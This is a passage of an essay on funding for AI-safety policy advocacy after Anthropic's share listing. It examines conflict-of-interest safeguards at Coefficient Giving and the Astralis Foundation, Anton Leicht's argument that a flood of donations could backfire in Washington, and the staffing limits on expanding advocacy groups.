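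Both accusations could be true of a group that promoted rules Anthropic already meets and its rivals don't, but never asked for anything that would slow Anthropic down. To rule this out, a group would have to show that it had backed a measure Anthropic opposed. PauseAI could do so easily. Public First Action would find it harder, and probably harder still if Anthropic's employees also become major donors.

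### What the safeguards leave out

On 22 October 2026 Coefficient Giving said that it and Good Ventures would by default keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They will donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that their funding of AI policy stays independent of any company's value. According to the foundation's page, as relayed by Manifund, the investments are expected to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

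This guards against Coefficient profiting from companies that its grantees might help or harm. But Coefficient also supports malaria work itself. If it invested $200 million and the shares doubled, the malaria charity would gain $200 million that Coefficient might otherwise have provided. Coefficient would still benefit indirectly, although it couldn't choose to spend the gain on AI policy. The phrase "by default" also allows exceptions.

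The policy applies to companies that Coefficient and Good Ventures invest in, but not to the Anthropic stake that Moskovitz and Tuna had already moved or to the personal ties and holdings of staff. It also doesn't prevent Coefficient from advising donors who made their fortunes at AI companies, and Coefficient is expanding that advisory work.

The Astralis Foundation goes further in one respect by taking no money from the major AI companies or their employees. Its published wording doesn't mention former employees or outside investors, so it might accept money from a venture capitalist with a large holding in Anthropic even though it would refuse it from a junior engineer there with a few shares. Astralis also can't control who else funds its grantees.

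A group that wanted to adopt the same rule would struggle to enforce it. If an Anthropic employee gives through a donor-advised fund, the recipient may see only the name of the fund's sponsor. Refusing all anonymous gifts would also turn away donors with no connection to AI. Even if a group could enforce the rule, it would give up what may soon be the largest new source of funding. Astralis can afford to do so partly because, unlike most advocacy groups, it already has many other donors.

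### Can Washington absorb the money?

In *The Flood*, an essay written before Anthropic's listing, Anton Leicht argues that the money could damage the cause it is supposed to help. He says only a handful of Washington groups have the staff, reputation and super PACs to use large political gifts, and that these groups mostly use the same tactics. New donors could give heavily to these groups or keep their money. If they gave, opponents would notice a few groups with enormous budgets and organise against them. Leicht says heavy spending by the industry has already made some candidates avoid the subject of AI altogether.

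Leicht's main example is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released as a draft in 2026. It would have turned the strongest state rules on advanced AI into federal law and given more money to the federal centre that tests AI models. In return, it would have overridden many state AI laws, as the industry had long wanted. Safety groups rejected it. ARI ran advertisements against Trahan that linked the loss of state laws to murders and school shootings. Leicht says the advertisements ignored what the bill would do for safety.

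Leicht traces this to two decisions. The groups are waiting because they believe that public concern is growing and will get them a better deal later. They also belong to an alliance with unions, child safety groups and populists of both parties, formed to defeat the 2025 proposal to ban state AI laws. Most of those allies would never give up state laws in exchange for rules on extreme risks. He calls both decisions reasonable and admits that he liked the draft. But he objects that no funder was backing a different strategy, so a politician who wanted to try that trade had no one to defend her.

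He proposes that donors build a wider range of organisations before the money arrives, including super PACs that suit different politicians and donors' beliefs. An employee who wants strict rules on advanced AI but dislikes broad technology regulation could then fund people who share those views, instead of the existing group whose views are closest to them.

The groups Leicht criticises have had some success. Their alliance helped defeat the ban on state laws twice in 2025, and in November 2026 voters elected a Congress that may offer better terms than the draft the groups rejected. If there were more safety groups with different demands, legislators could also choose the one that asked for least and then claim that AI safety advocates supported the bill. Leicht might answer that a modest law is better than none, but the groups dispute that.

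His remedy also does little to change where the money comes from. Ten super PACs financed by Anthropic's staff would have ten strategies, but opponents could still describe them all as Anthropic's. Guardrails Alliance spent 2026 teaching politicians that AI money was a liability, and an opponent could easily turn that message on candidates who take money from AI company employees. Donors from outside the industry would reduce this problem more than another organisation would.

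Staffing is a more ordinary limit on spending. At the Center for AI Policy's cost of $160,000 per employee, the middle estimate of $17 million a year would pay for about 100 more advocates. Jason Green-Lowe counted fewer than 56 in the country in 2025. He estimated that finding each new employee takes 80 hours, so finding 100 would take one recruiter about four years, though several recruiters could do it in one. Whether 100 suitable people exist is less certain, given the applicants he had in 2024. Money can be spent much faster on advertising, as it was in the 2026 elections, but such spending is the most likely to provoke the backlash Leicht fears.

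Expanding before the gifts arrive is also risky, because most of the shares are locked up until at least spring 2027, the founders can change their minds about giving, and the stock has already fallen below its listing price once. A group that hires this winter in the hope of gifts next summer could end up like the FTX Future Fund's grantees, with new staff and no donor. Existing funders could reduce that risk by guaranteeing the first year's salaries, which would cost about $16 million for 100 people.
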